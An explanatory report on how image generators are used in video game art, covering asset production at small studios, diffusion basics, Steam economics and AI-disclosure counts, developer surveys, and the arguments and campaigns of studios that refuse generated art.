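# Generative AI in video game art: what studios do, what players accept and what happens to artists

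## How small studios make game art and where image generators enter

Video game art is everything a player sees in a game and its advertising, from characters and backgrounds to menu icons. Developers call each piece an art asset. Until a few years ago, studios had to draw, model, buy or borrow nearly all of their assets. They can now also use generative AI, which is software trained on large collections of existing work to produce new images, text, sound or code on request. The most important of these tools for art are image generators, such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which make pictures from a written description or another picture.

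Generative AI differs from procedural generation, in which a game builds content from rules that a designer wrote, as *Minecraft* does with its landscapes. Procedural generation is decades old and players accept it, but not all players or developers accept image generators, and acceptance is lowest in independent studios. An independent studio has between one person and a few dozen and is not owned by a large publisher, though definitions vary. *Generative AI in Game Development* (Ternar, Denisova and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of ten qualitative studies, classes a studio of 12 people as mid-sized.

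### From sketch to store page

In a role-playing game, the portrait of an innkeeper who talks to the player begins as text. According to *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (2026), early production usually starts with a writer, who works out the world and its characters and puts them into a document with short visual descriptions and reference images from the internet. A visual designer then makes drafts from that document. These drafts are concept art, drawings that settle how a game will look but don't appear in the released game. An artist might sketch a dozen innkeepers before anyone decides on his age, coat or colours, because throwing away a sketch wastes much less work than throwing away a finished painting.

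Meanwhile, the programmer building the dialogue box needs a placeholder, a temporary asset used until the final one replaces it. It can be a grey square, a crop of the sketch or an unrelated photo.

For the final portrait, the artist works at high resolution and keeps outline, colour and shadow on separate layers of the file. When the script calls for an angry innkeeper, the layers let the artist repaint the eyes and mouth and leave the rest alone. The artist then exports a flat image with a transparent background. Someone imports it into the game engine, a program such as Unity or Godot that combines art, sound and code into a running game, and links each expression to the right lines of dialogue. If the innkeeper is appealing enough, he may also appear in the store art, the images that advertise the game on its store page.

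Who does all this depends on headcount. The division below is typical, and plenty of studios depart from it.

| Step | Studio of one | Studio of five | Studio of thirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and references | The developer, often only in their head | Designer or writer | Writer and art director |
| Concept art | The developer, or nobody | The studio's one artist | Concept artist |
| Placeholder | The developer | Programmer | Programmer or level designer |
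| Final portrait | The developer or a freelancer | The same artist | Character artist or illustrator |
| Import into the engine | The developer | Programmer or artist | Technical artist |
| Store art | The developer or a freelancer | The artist or a freelancer | Marketing artist or outside illustrator |

### Getting art without a staff artist

A solo developer who can program but not draw has trouble with almost every row of that table, and did long before image generators existed. The obvious solution is to hire a freelancer, who paints the innkeeper for a fee, usually with an agreed number of revisions and a contract that gives the studio the right to sell the result. Freelancers deliver exactly what the game needs, but the bill grows with every character. Many developers therefore hire one only for the store art, where a single picture matters most.

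Asset packs cost far less. These are ready-made sets of characters, furniture or scenery that an artist sells to any number of buyers through online shops. Other games therefore contain the same art, and packs by different artists rarely match. Free assets have the same drawbacks, and developers also have to check their licences. Some allow any use, some require a credit, and some forbid commercial use.

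A developer can also choose a style simple enough to make alone. The heroes of Mike Bithell's *Thomas Was Alone* (2012) are plain coloured rectangles, and the narration gives them their personalities. This works well when it suits the game's design, but it helps less when the developer wants to make a lavish painted fantasy.

### How an image generator works

Most image generators use a method called diffusion. Companies train them on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures or more, which they have gathered largely from the web and mostly without asking the people who made them. The training program takes one picture and mixes in random noise, like static on an old television. In the standard formula, the noisy picture equals √a times the original plus √(1 − a) times the noise, where a runs from 1 (the untouched picture) to 0 (only noise). A neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic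 with billions of adjustable numbers, takes the noisy picture, the caption and the noise level and estimates the noise. The program compares that estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this with other pictures for millions of rounds.

Making a new picture runs the process the other way:

1. A second network turns the prompt, say "elderly innkeeper, red beard, oil painting", into a list of numbers.
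2. The program fills a canvas with pure noise.
3. The trained network estimates which part of the canvas is noise, given the prompt, and the program removes some of it.
4. The program repeats this, classically a few dozen times. Broad shapes appear early and details late.

The same prompt produces a different innkeeper when the starting noise changes, so people generate many and pick one. To reduce computation, many systems work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end.

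Some generators work differently. OpenAI's first DALL·E, in 2021, used a Transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, to build a picture piece by piece. According to Ternar and colleagues, DALL·E 2 switched to diffusion and produced more realistic images that matched the prompt more closely. Some newer systems have returned to the piece-by-piece method or combine it with diffusion.

The basic output of either method is a flat grid of pixels, with no layers and no skeleton for an animator to move. The innkeeper the network produced a minute ago also has no effect on its next picture unless someone feeds that image back in.

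### What generators can supply in 2026

One of the best-known complaints of 2023 was that image generators, which had no memory of earlier requests, drew two different men when asked for the same innkeeper twice. That complaint mostly no longer applies. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published in November, advertises edits that keep a character's details consistent between rounds, and low-quality images in as little as six seconds. Ideogram, a rival, lists character consistency among its features, and May (2026), in *Adobe solves one of AI's most maddening problems*, reported in June that Adobe was also upgrading its character consistency.

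These are mostly companies describing their own products. Character.ai, a platform where people create characters and chat with them, is less satisfied. It explained in *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026) that no general-purpose model keeps a character recognisable at the speed and cost it needs, so it retrains an open model, Qwen-Image. But Character.ai has millions of users who tap once and accept the first result. A studio that wants forty portraits can generate ten versions of each and keep the best one, so it can probably now get consistent characters by selecting carefully.

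Animation is harder because details have to stay consistent from frame to frame. Images 2.6 can turn a character into a short looping GIF, which is enough for an advertisement, but a game character that walks in four directions needs a set of frames in which the feet land in the same place and details such as coat buttons don't disappear. Pixel art is the strictest case, since a whole figure may be only 32 to 128 pixels high. *Neural Controlled Directional Frame Generation for Sprite Animation* (2026) says such frames need sharp edges, a small fixed palette, proper transparency and precision to the single pixel, because one wrong dot shows. Developers also want the same input to give the same output every time, so that they can edit part of a sequence without changing the rest, but diffusion starts from random noise. The paper reports no earlier method that can repeatably generate the previous,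 middle or next frame of a pixel-art animation on demand. It proposes one itself, so it may overstate the gap, but its requirements are sound and a looping GIF does not meet them.

Image generators have improved more at editing images than at producing layered files. Ideogram says that version 4.6 of its model changes one part of an image and leaves the rest untouched. That should mostly meet the needs of a studio that wants an angry version of an innkeeper's portrait, since only the mouth has to change. Ideogram also offers editable text layers and a background remover. But an animator who wants to move the innkeeper's arm still needs the arm on its own layer, with the hidden part of the coat painted in behind it, and editable text layers don't provide that.

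The evidence on 3D models is older and more limited. A usable model needs a clean surface mesh that bends properly at the joints and is light enough for the game to run at full speed, and a shape can look fine in a preview while failing on both counts. Tools such as Meshy and Luma AI generate textured models from a prompt or a picture, but Ternar and colleagues found that 3D output was rarely fit for use in a game without editing. One of their ten studies followed two developers through a ten-day project, in which they produced good 2D concept art easily but struggled to get usable 3D assets. Ternar and colleagues call the 3D findings indicative. The studies also stop in the summer of 2025, which is a long time ago for this technology, so a developer choosing a tool today is better off testing it than relying on them.

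Keeping a style coherent across a whole game is a different problem from keeping a character consistent. Even when each picture is good, the set can look as if many different people made it. In the studies that Ternar and colleagues reviewed, backgrounds drifted in style more than characters did, and acceptable results came more often from choosing among many outputs than from a single excellent one. A studio can now train a custom model on its own drawings, which helps, but somebody has to make or select those drawings first. None of the ten studies gave evidence that generated material could go into a game without human revision. The 2026 tools have surely reduced the revision a single portrait needs, but it is much less clear whether they have done so for an entire game.

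### Where the generated picture ends up

Arguments about generated art tend to be more about what a picture is used for than how good it is. A generated picture of an innkeeper, for example, could be concept art for a human artist who then paints the version players see, or a placeholder to be replaced before release. It could also be a shipped asset, which is part of the game people buy, or store art, which is seen by everyone who comes across the game, including people who never buy it. A developer may accept one of these uses and find another intolerable. The AI disclosure that developers fill in for their store pages on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, covers some of these uses.

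Art meant only for use during development can still reach players. Studios sometimes forget to replace placeholders before release. An artist who paints over a generated sketch carries some of its composition into the final portrait. Concept art is not part of the game itself, but buyers can now see it in the screenshot section of a Steam store page. Valve, the company that runs Steam, announced in 2016 that it would restrict that section to real screenshots. *Steam、ゲーム審査の申請増加で「Steam経由5分以上のプレイ」を提出要件に追加* (稲川, 2026), an article on the Japanese trade site GameBusiness.jp, reports that Valve relaxed the rule in November 2026. Developers may now upload concept art there if they put it in the right category and include at least five screenshots of actual play.

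### How a small studio earns money on Steam

A developer pays Valve $100 to list a game on Steam, and Valve credits the fee back once the game has brought in $1,000. Valve's staff check the store page and the game before release. The developer can publish the page months ahead, and players who like the look of the game can add it to a wishlist. Valve's *Wishlists* explains that these players are notified automatically when the game comes out or goes on discount. Most of them have never played it at that stage, so they are judging it by a trailer, some screenshots and the capsule, the small banner that represents a game around the shop. Valve's *Graphical Asset Rules* restrict a capsule to little more than the game's artwork and name, so developers cannot add review quotes and have to rely on the picture to persuade players.

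Studios also cannot buy a place on the front page, because Valve sells no advertising space. According to Valve's *Visibility on Steam*, each new game enters a pool at launch, and when a player opens the queue of new releases, the system favours the games with the fewest views so far, so every game gets a small audience. After that, visibility depends chiefly on whether people buy and play the game. A game that sells well may reach the front page's "New and Trending" list, but other popular releases can quickly push it off if there are many of them. Visits to the store page do not directly affect visibility, and neither do wishlists, with a few exceptions. Review scores matter only if they fall below 40% positive. Good store art therefore does not directly raise a game's visibility, but it can help by attracting early buyers.

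Valve usually keeps 30% of each sale. Its share drops to 25% on a game's earnings beyond $10 million and to 20% beyond $50 million, but few independent games approach those sums. In *Revealed*, his analysis of Valve's figures for 2025, Carless notes that developers other than Valve received 76% of revenue on average, and estimates that only 23% of revenue fell under the 30% rate. The vast majority of developers still paid that rate, but a small number of very large games dominate the average.

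In an opinion piece, *Here's What Valve Should Do With The $20 Billion*, Walker (2026) gives the example of a lone developer who sells 5,000 copies at $20. Valve takes $30,000 of the $100,000. The developer would actually receive a little less than the remaining $70,000, because Valve subtracts taxes, returns and chargebacks before it splits the money. If those came to a tenth, the developer would receive 70% of $90,000, or $63,000. Split among five people who had worked for two years, that is $6,300 each per year. Revenue of $100,000 is a respectable result. According to PCGamesN's *Valve claims over 5,000 Steam games earned more than $100,000 last year*, 5,863 games passed that mark in 2025, including games released in earlier years.

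Small studios are competing with many more new games for attention. 稲川 (2026) reported in *Steamへのリリース手数料、25倍の約40万円にすべき？* that Mike Rose, who founded the independent publisher No More Robots, put the number of new games on Steam at about 1,200 a month in 2024, 1,800 in 2025 and 3,600 in October 2026. Rose and the developer Rami Ismail blame mass-produced AI games for most of the increase, but Valve has not said so. Kerr (2026) reported in *Valve says Steam reviews are taking 12 business days* that the company acknowledged a significant influx of games but attributed the delays in its pre-release checks to submissions that need a second look. Rose and Ismail discussed raising the listing fee from $100 to $2,500 to make mass-producing games unprofitable, though solo developers releasing a single game would have to pay it too.

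## How many studios use image generators and what developers think of them

Nobody has counted the studios that use image generators. The closest substitute is the number of Steam games with an AI disclosure, which developers have to add when players will see or hear generated material. In November 2026 a record 5,253 games came out on Steam, and 2,790 of them (53%) had a disclosure, according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026), which took its figures from SteamDB, an independent site that tracks Steam's catalogue. These figures count games rather than studios, so a developer who releases ten games is counted ten times. Output Lag points out that the games with disclosures range from those with a single generated texture to those built mostly from generated assets.

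### Counts of disclosed games

Published full-year estimates of the share of Steam releases that disclose generative AI use differ by a factor of two. Bazzaz and Cooper (2026), in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, report 5.6% for 2024 and 10.3% for 2025. SteamDB's totals, published on 1 December in GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*, give about twice those shares. So does a Reddit user's analysis of Steam's records for some 63,600 releases, reported by 松本 (2026) in *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*. An analysis by the group Totally Human, reported in VGC's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use 'are up 800%' this year* (2025), is close to these higher estimates, at 20% for the first half of 2025.

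| Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazzaz and Cooper | 5.6% | 10.3% | no figure |
| GamesRadar+, from SteamDB | 12.0% | 22.1% | 41.7% (to 1 December) |
| 松本, from the Reddit count | 13.2% | 24.0% | 40.1% (to the end of October) |
| VGC, from Totally Human | no figure | 20% (to mid-year) | no figure |

Bazzaz and Cooper used two lists to calculate what share of Steam games disclose using generative AI. They queried Valve's servers for every application on Steam, which gave them a total of 158,899. They then copied 5,970 games with disclosures by hand from SteamDB, which doesn't allow automated collection. Their figures would be too low if the first list was too long or the second too short.

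The first list, with 158,899 entries, is probably somewhat too long. Totally Human counted nearly 8,000 disclosed games in mid-2025, or 7% of the Steam library, which implies a library of about 114,000 games, so the list likely contains other things too. The second list seems to be the bigger problem, because it most likely misses about half of the disclosed games. Applying Bazzaz and Cooper's percentages to SteamDB's yearly totals gives about 1,030 disclosed games for 2024 and 2,180 for 2025. The total of about 3,200 fits their statement that they found over 3,000 from those two years, but SteamDB now lists 6,892. Their full list of 5,970 is also shorter than Totally Human's list from mid-2025, and much shorter than the 10,000 or more disclosed games they cite for February 2026.

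Timing explains a little of the difference. The pseudonymous analyst fragwyz checked archived store pages for *Three years of AI on Steam* and found that 22% of the better-earning games that disclose AI use had added the disclosure after release, many around January 2026, when Valve rewrote its policy. Counts made today are therefore slightly higher than the number of games that disclosed AI use at launch. Even so, 20% or a bit more is a much better estimate for 2025 than 10%.

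The same analyst checked the store pages of all 53,597 games that came out between July 2023 and July 2026. By the end of that period, about one new game in three had a disclosure. The rise started in February 2024, when the share jumped from about 1% to about 7% because the first games submitted under Valve's new rule were coming out. McFerran (2026), in *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'*, compares the 49.9% of October 2026 with the 1.7% of January 2024, when the disclosure system had barely begun. October 2025, at 26.4%, is a fairer starting point, and the share has nearly doubled since then.

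fragwyz also extended the trend and expected disclosed games to pass half of all releases in 2027 or 2028, while stressing that this was a scenario and not a forecast. They passed it in November 2026.

Most of the growth in Steam releases this year comes from games that disclose generative AI. SteamDB lists 8,384 more games for the first eleven months of 2026 than for the whole of 2025, and 7,634 more with a disclosure. That fits Rose and Ismail's view that AI is behind most of the flood of releases, although a disclosure doesn't prove that a game was mass-produced. In the last few months, games without a disclosure have also increased, from about 1,320 a month in the most recent part of fragwyz's census to 2,463 in November. Generative AI may account for part of this growth too, because developers don't have to disclose AI that only writes code, and some conceal uses they should disclose.

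### Demos at Steam Next Fest

Steam Next Fest is a recurring event where developers offer free demos, mostly of unfinished games. *Steam Next Fest is not a gamejam* (Cartic P, 2026) lists AI disclosures for 507 of about 2,960 demos in October 2025, or 17%. *How Invokyr sold ~250k copies with... Jumanji horror cool?* (Carless, 2026) gives later figures from GameDiscoverCo, the research company Carless founded: 21.2% in February 2026, 26.5% in June and 34.6% in October, or 2,498 of 7,217 demos. The share thus doubled in a year, and the number of demos with disclosures grew almost fivefold.

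Here too, the percentage depends on what people count. For the June event, *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos* (Washenko, 2026) used SteamDB's list, on which 1,704 of 8,700 entries (just under 20%) had a disclosure. GameDiscoverCo found 1,163 disclosures among 4,382 demos (26.5%) for the same event. SteamDB's list was almost exactly twice as long, possibly because Steam gives a game and its demo separate entries. Counting both would double the total without doubling the disclosures.

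The October figure of 34.6% is well below the 49.9% for games released that month. Developers who prepare a demo months before launch may be more committed than those who publish a game as soon as it is playable, but no one has tested this.

The uses behind these numbers can be very small. GameDiscoverCo opened five of the October disclosures at random and found that they mostly concerned things like store page icons and placeholder translations. Five is a tiny sample, and Carless suspects that some developers admit to small uses to keep quiet about larger ones. A week later, in the subtitle of *The hidden AI signifier in Next Fest* (2026), he warned readers that they can't just add up public disclosures.

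### How many disclosures concern images

About three in five disclosures mention generated images. Totally Human found 60% in 2025, and the Reddit count in 松本 gives 63% for art, compared with 30% for text and translation, 26% for store pages and marketing, 21% for music, 16% for code and 7% for voices. These add up to more than 100% because many games use AI for several things. In 8% of disclosed games, developers used AI only for the store page. If the 63% holds for 2026 releases, then developers of about a quarter of this year's new games disclose using generated art in the game or its marketing.

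The wording of the disclosures makes any such breakdown rough. Developers write the text themselves, and 80 Level's *The number of Steam games featuring gen AI has increased eightfold* criticizes some of them for burying a simple list of uses in vague language. fragwyz compared the disclosures of 138 games that had at least 1,000 reviews with those of 400 randomly chosen games that had fewer than 50 after nine months or more. Among the games with few reviews, the median disclosure was 13 words long and 72% mentioned images. Among the games with many reviews, the median was 22 words and 57% mentioned images, while voices and translation came up about three times as often.

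Obscure games also account for most of the disclosures. According to the Reddit count, 47% of 2026 releases with fewer than ten reviews had one, compared with 14% of those with a thousand or more. People who mostly play popular games will therefore come across far fewer disclosed games than the monthly totals suggest, though GamesRadar+ notes that *Arc Raiders*, *Crimson Desert* and *NBA 2K27* all have disclosures. These figures don't show whether disclosure itself reduces sales.

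### What people in the industry told GDC

*2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) is the largest recent survey of people who make games. The Game Developers Conference (GDC), an annual industry event in San Francisco, and the research firm Omdia questioned over 2,300 people for it. The survey opened before Valve announced its Steam Machine in November 2025, so the answers date from around the end of that year. GDC spent the year before the survey on "community outreach", mainly to reach more people outside the United States. It describes no random selection, so its margin of error of three percentage points doesn't account for bias in who chose to answer. GDC calls the result "far from truly representative of the global community". Of the respondents, 54% lived in the United States and 55% had attended the conference in the past decade.

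Of these respondents, 36% used generative AI in their jobs. The share was 30% at game studios and 58% at publishers, support companies and marketing firms. Use was more common among upper management (47%) than among people in the lower ranks (29%).

Most of this use had little to do with art. Of the users, 81% did research or brainstorming with it, 47% wrote emails or handled other daily tasks, 47% got help with code and 35% made prototypes. Only 19% generated assets, or about 7% of everyone GDC surveyed, since users made up 36% of the sample. Some of those assets may have been sounds or text. Midjourney was the most popular image generator, used by 17% of users, compared with 74% for ChatGPT.

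The share of professionals who generate assets (7%) is much lower than the share of new Steam games that disclose AI (half), partly because the two figures describe quite different groups. One person using Midjourney is enough for a game to need a disclosure, while a large studio may employ hundreds of artists who never use it. Full-time and part-time solo developers made up only 8% of GDC's respondents, and beginners who publish their first game without knowing anyone in the industry probably never heard of the survey. The survey is also almost a year old, and only about a quarter of new games had a disclosure when people answered it.

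GDC does not split AI use by studio size, and its category of independent studios would be too broad to serve as a substitute. At independents that had been in business for five years or more, 68% of respondents worked with at least 20 people, while 77% of those at younger independents worked with fewer than 20. The only related figure is for large-budget "AAA" studios, where 30% of AI users had tools built by their own company, compared with 21% of users overall.

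Developers are more likely to work for a company that uses generative AI than to use it themselves. About half of respondents (52%) said that their company or department used it, including 35% of those who did not use it themselves. Among respondents, 16% worked for companies that banned it completely and 6% for companies that required it. A senior artist in Ukraine told GDC, "I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired."

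Executives report even wider use. The consulting firm Vivrato surveyed game executives in 2026 and found that 94% of their companies used AI in at least one of nine stages of production. But 52% rated the depth of that use at three out of ten or lower, and Carless, who reported the results, suspected some posturing.

### Whether hostility has tripled

Of GDC's respondents, 52% said generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, and 7% said it was having a positive one. The negative share was highest among people in visual and technical arts (64%), followed by designers and writers (63%) and programmers (59%). Among executives and people in business operations, 19% were positive.

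GDC warns that the 52% is difficult to compare with its earlier figures for hostility, 30% in 2025 and 18% in 2024, because the survey has changed. GDC rewrote questions, looked for respondents in new places and did more to include marketers, investors and support staff. It says reliable comparisons will have to wait until 2027.

These changes probably did not cause the rise in the negative share. The groups GDC expanded include many people in business roles, who like generative AI more than developers do, so their larger presence should have lowered the negative share. Artists could have raised it, but they were only 16% of the sample. Even if the 2025 survey had included no artists, and GDC had then replaced people who had no objections with artists, that would explain only 10 of the 22 points of the rise.

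Changes in the questions are harder to rule out. GDC thinks that dropping the answer "maybe" from its question on unions may have raised the share in favour. The AI question still offered a middle answer, "mixed", in 2026, but the share who chose it fell from 51% to 30%, almost exactly as much as the negative share rose. Most likely, many people with mixed views became negative. Job losses may also have affected the answers, as 28% of respondents had lost a job in the previous two years. Hostility has clearly grown a lot, but the data are not precise enough to show that it tripled.

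Students seem to feel much the same. GDC surveyed just over 50 of them, and 57% called the effect negative, but the sample is too small for a firm figure. Their teachers tended to call the effect "mixed".

### The reasons developers give

Researchers had been asking developers about this for several years before the GDC survey, mostly in interviews and on forums. Bazzaz and Cooper summarise the main studies. In the earliest, published in 2023, Vimpari and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals in the Finnish games industry about image generators. The interviewees felt that adoption was urgent and inevitable, an "adapt-or-die" situation, but they also worried about copyright and losing their jobs. They were discussing the first generation of popular tools, before anyone knew how many people would adopt them.

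In a 2024 study, Boucher and colleagues looked at developers at the start of their careers. These developers cared about whether the tools work and whether employers want them, but loyalty to fellow developers and concern for the future of the profession mattered just as much. Self-interest and solidarity are hard to separate here, because a person who hopes to be hired as a junior artist has a stake in whether studios still need one.

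Studies of independent developers found more division. Panchanadikar and Freeman (2024) analysed 3,091 posts from online communities of independent developers and concluded that generative AI both helps and threatens their attempts to make games in new ways. In a related 2024 study, some independents spoke of a "new golden era" in which far more people could make a game, while others dismissed generated assets as "slap comps", meaning hasty, rough mock-ups. Both groups were small developers with little money, so a lack of money alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Alharthi's study of game design, published in May 2025, reports a similar mixture of views, with faster brainstorming and less repetitive work but doubts about originality.

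All of this fieldwork took place in mid-2025 or earlier, and some of it is out of date. Complaints about crude output refer to tools that companies have since replaced several times. The worry about jobs is still relevant, because image generators become a bigger threat to illustrators as their output improves. Objections to how companies gathered their training pictures don't depend on the quality of the output.

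At the end of 2025, GDC collected written answers from over 1,600 people about what guided their decisions on generative AI. In about 30% of the answers, people opposed using it for anything, though this figure is approximate because GDC sorted the answers with its own AI tool. The main objections were the source of the training data, energy use and the loss of jobs. Support was mostly for tasks such as code assistance and prototyping.

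Developers who used the tools repeatedly cited money and time. An executive at a young independent studio in California said that AI let a small team do more than it otherwise could. A solo developer in Germany thought that making a game with AI was better than not making it at all. An artist who works alone in Washington state said they couldn't compete without some AI, but refused to put any of its output into the game. A designer in California told nobody about using AI for fear of a backlash, which is one more reason to treat the counts of disclosed games as a minimum.

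The owner of an established independent studio in Norway said it had no use for now for software that makes assets, because its people enjoyed making the game, a reason that had little to do with ethics or quality. The studio might consider such tools once it had grown, if they were practical and ethically sourced.

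## The case for refusing generated art

About 30% of the written answers that GDC collected rejected generative AI for every purpose. The share opposed to generated art is probably higher, because some developers accept AI-written code but don't want AI to draw their characters. Possibility Space's *In Defence Of Giving A Shit* (2026), a blog post by a judge at the Independent Games Festival (IGF), reports that many of the festival's judges objected to any ban, while many others would have accepted one on art or music but not on code.

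Two collections give developers' reasons for refusing generative AI in their own words. For GamesRadar+'s *It creates lesser games*, published in July 2026, a journalist interviewed 25 independent developers who avoid the technology. Some saw it as a threat to their reputation, a trap for beginners or a legal risk they couldn't take, and others found it impractical. *All The Video Game Studios That Refuse To Use Generative AI* (Grayson, 2026) is a list on the site Aftermath that was still growing in November. Its entries range from Achtung Autobahn's, which reads only "AI sucks", to statements of several paragraphs. Neither collection is a representative sample, so they don't show how many developers refuse.

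### Why developers refuse

The best-known argument is that the companies behind image generators mostly took their training pictures without asking, paid the artists nothing, and now sell a product that competes with those artists for commissions. Parrish's *Indie Game Developers Market Their Games as 'AI-Free' to Stand Out* quotes Alex Kanaris-Sotiriou, co-founder of the studio Polygon Treehouse, who thinks it unfair to use "other people's work without permission to generate artwork". Defenders of the tools often reply that human artists also learn by studying other people's pictures, but a company that copies hundreds of millions of pictures can sell the result to every studio at once, which no artist can do even after years of study.

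Aetheric Games, the studio behind *Temple Of Snek*, takes a stricter position in Grayson's list. It treats everything a generator produces as unethical because users can't check where a company got its training material, or how it treated the people who sorted and moderated that material, who are often poorly paid workers in developing countries. Applied consistently, that rule would also exclude the studio's own computers, because no buyer can trace every mineral in them. But unlike generated pictures, computers are necessary for making video games.

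Other refusers are more worried about the artists who could lose their jobs. In *On Generative AI Usage in the Games Industry*, a manifesto published in November 2026, the British union IWGB Game Workers and other European unions argue that employers use generative AI for tasks they used to give to juniors. They say beginners then can't find the jobs where they would have learned the trade, and the industry eventually runs short of experienced people.

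This argument applies even to many solo developers who could never have hired an artist, because they would have bought an asset pack or paid a freelancer for the capsule, and artists earn money from both. It also resembles the case for joining a boycott, since one developer's refusal saves nobody's job but a shared norm against generated art might save some. The 19 IGF jurors who published a statement against generative AI in the same month agree about the limits of individual refusal, writing that "change does not come at the individual level".

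Another argument for refusing generated art is that the act of drawing has value. "Making things is the whole point," Bradley Boothe of Freshly Baked Games told GamesRadar+. À La Mode Games, the studio behind *Sorry We're Closed*, told Grayson much the same, and added that it was easier for them not to use AI. Enjoyment is reason enough for a studio to draw its own art, but drawing also affects the game. An artist who paints an innkeeper has to decide what his hands are doing and whether his coat is clean. The script rarely covers such details, and sometimes the drawing changes it, as when a patched elbow gives the writer the idea that the inn is failing. The prompt "elderly innkeeper, red beard" specifies only his age, job and beard, and the model fills in the rest from patterns in its training pictures. PC Gamer's *Every moment flawed and messy because we are, also* reports a statement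 in which D-Cell Games, maker of the rhythm game *Unbeatable*, treats human flaws as part of what gives its work value.

Developers who generate pictures make decisions too, mostly by choosing which ones to keep. But a human artist can also tell them that a character doesn't suit the story. For *A Potential Teammate?*, Panchanadikar and Freeman interviewed 15 independent developers, who thought current AI systems still lacked the independence and interdependence of a teammate.

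Some who refuse generated art think it makes games worse. À La Mode Games, for example, mentions "lacklustre results". Complaints about malformed single pictures are mostly out of date, but the style can still drift across a whole game's generated pictures, and correcting that takes time the generator was supposed to save. The worry about beginners is related, presumably because someone who generates every picture never learns to make or fix one.

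The last argument is that generated art makes a developer look careless. GamesRadar+'s *Iron Lung and Dusk creator says using generative AI in games* quotes David Szymanski, who says it works as "a big neon sign" telling players that the developer doesn't care. Abandoned Sheep, the studio behind *Schrodinger's Cat Burglar*, asks in Grayson's list why anyone should care about art that its maker couldn't be bothered to create. Someone browsing Steam can't see whether the puzzles are good or the save system works, so they have to judge how much care went into the game by its art, and a generated picture doesn't show that care even if it's attractive.

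Abandoned Sheep's own experience shows how unreliable this evidence is. An artist made the game's main promotional picture by hand in 2022, and people accused the studio of generating it. The studio commissioned another picture from the same artist, and people said that one was generated too.

### Which arguments depend on today's generators

Imagine two better generators. Its makers trained one only on work they had licensed, and the other produces flawless pictures.

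| Argument | Trained only on licensed work | Flawless pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Consent and pay | Mostly fails | Survives |
| Artists' jobs | Survives | Survives and grows stronger |
| Decisions made while drawing | Survives | Survives |
| Worse games | Survives | Fails |
| Carelessness | Mostly survives | Survives if players find out |

Licensing would answer Kanaris-Sotiriou's objection if artists had agreed to this particular use and been paid fairly. A contract with a stock-image site, signed before image generators were known, might legally permit the use even if the artist objects to it. Aetheric Games would also want someone independent to check the training data. A licence would not help an illustrator who loses commissions, and it would not reduce the electricity a generator uses, which is another common objection.

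If generated pictures were flawless, the complaint that they make games worse would no longer apply, but the unions' case would, because the unions explicitly decline to discuss the quality of the output. Eric Berger, Boothe's colleague at Freshly Baked Games, told GamesRadar+ that he doesn't really care about something a machine has made and "polished to perfection". The argument about drawing would also still apply, because even with a generator that drew exactly what they had in mind, developers would need an idea first, and many artists discover what they want by drawing. But a generator can also surprise its user with a useful idea, so this argument does not prove that games with generated art must be less thoughtful.

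If generated art became flawless, players could no longer recognise it by looking, so a developer who didn't disclose it would no longer seem careless for using it. Good hand-made art would also stop counting in a developer's favour, and artists would need some other way to show that they had made it.

The arguments about artists' jobs and the value of drawing are therefore the hardest to answer with better technology. A developer who values drawing has a good reason to draw, but only a weak reason to object when others don't. Harm to artists is a reason to object to other people's choices, and the organised campaigns rely on it much more than on the value of drawing.

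### How refusers organise

Much of this campaigning is a response to executives who treat generative AI as inevitable. In November 2025 the head of Nexon, publisher of *Arc Raiders*, said that people should assume every game company was using AI. GamesRadar+'s *We would rather cut off our own arms* reports that independent developers contradicted him, but suggests that they had misread him, as he seemed to be defending human creativity.

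Polygon Treehouse offers a free "No Gen AI" seal, a golden cog that any developer can put on a store page or website. *Rosewater*, *Astral Ascent* and *Quarterstaff* are among the games that display it, according to GamesHub's *Indie Developers and Voice Actors Are Drawing a Line*. Kanaris-Sotiriou told Wen (2026), in *It might be impossible to develop a game*, that Polygon Treehouse does not track who uses the seal. It is therefore a promise by the developer, not a certificate, but players can hold the developer to it. Public lists serve a similar purpose, including Higher Plain Games' *Devs without Gen-AI* (2026), which its editors keep updating.

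The publisher Hooded Horse, known for the city builder *Manor Lords*, bans generated assets in its contracts. According to Spilled's *Indie publisher Hooded Horse bans generative AI assets in contracts*, the clause covers art, audio and writing, and the company won't sign a studio that wants to use generated assets. Its head, Tim Bender, also advises developers against generated placeholders. In PC Gamer's *We will f*ck up*, he points to *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, which launched with some still in it and, according to VGC's *Clair Obscur*, lost two Indie Game Awards over its use of generative AI. PC Gamer describes the ban as covering early drafts too, but the contract probably covers only what goes into the game, since Bender uses the word "advise" there and "recommend" in GamesRadar+'s *If we're publishing the game, 'no f***ing AI assets'*.

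Bender does not expect to have to enforce the clause against his developers, because they agree with it. He worries more about the outside firms and freelancers they hire. An employee of one art contractor had already generated icons for *Workers & Resources: Soviet Republic* despite explicit instructions not to, and Hooded Horse removed them with a patch. "We will fuck up," Bender told PC Gamer, and he promised to remove any generated art the company discovers.

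Unions can put pressure on employers as well as on developers. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Video Game Union Manifesto Calls On Consumers* lists six unions behind the November manifesto, from Britain, Ireland, France, Spain, Germany and Italy. They count concept art and reference material that players never see as uses of generative AI. The unions ask game workers to avoid the technology as far as possible and employers to stop forcing it on staff, as 松本 (2026) reports in *“生成AI”関連の共同マニフェストを欧州のゲーム労組などが公開*. They also demand regulation, according to Kerr (2026) in *GenAI does not create, it appropriates*. They ask players to support games made without generative AI and to "be vocal about disliking GenAI in games", as quoted by Parker (2026) in *Video Game Union Manifesto Calls On Consumers*.

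Parts of the manifesto are better supported than others. In the GDC survey, only 6% of respondents worked for companies that required generative AI, so outright compulsion seems fairly rare. The unions also count indirect pressure as compulsion, such as a schedule that nobody can meet without the tools, but that is much harder to measure. They base their claims about fatigue and poor judgement on research that seems to concern chatbots and office work, and it may not apply to painting. Their point about choice is stronger. Companies often present generative AI as empowering workers, and the unions reply that this could only be true if every worker were free to decide whether, when and how to use it.

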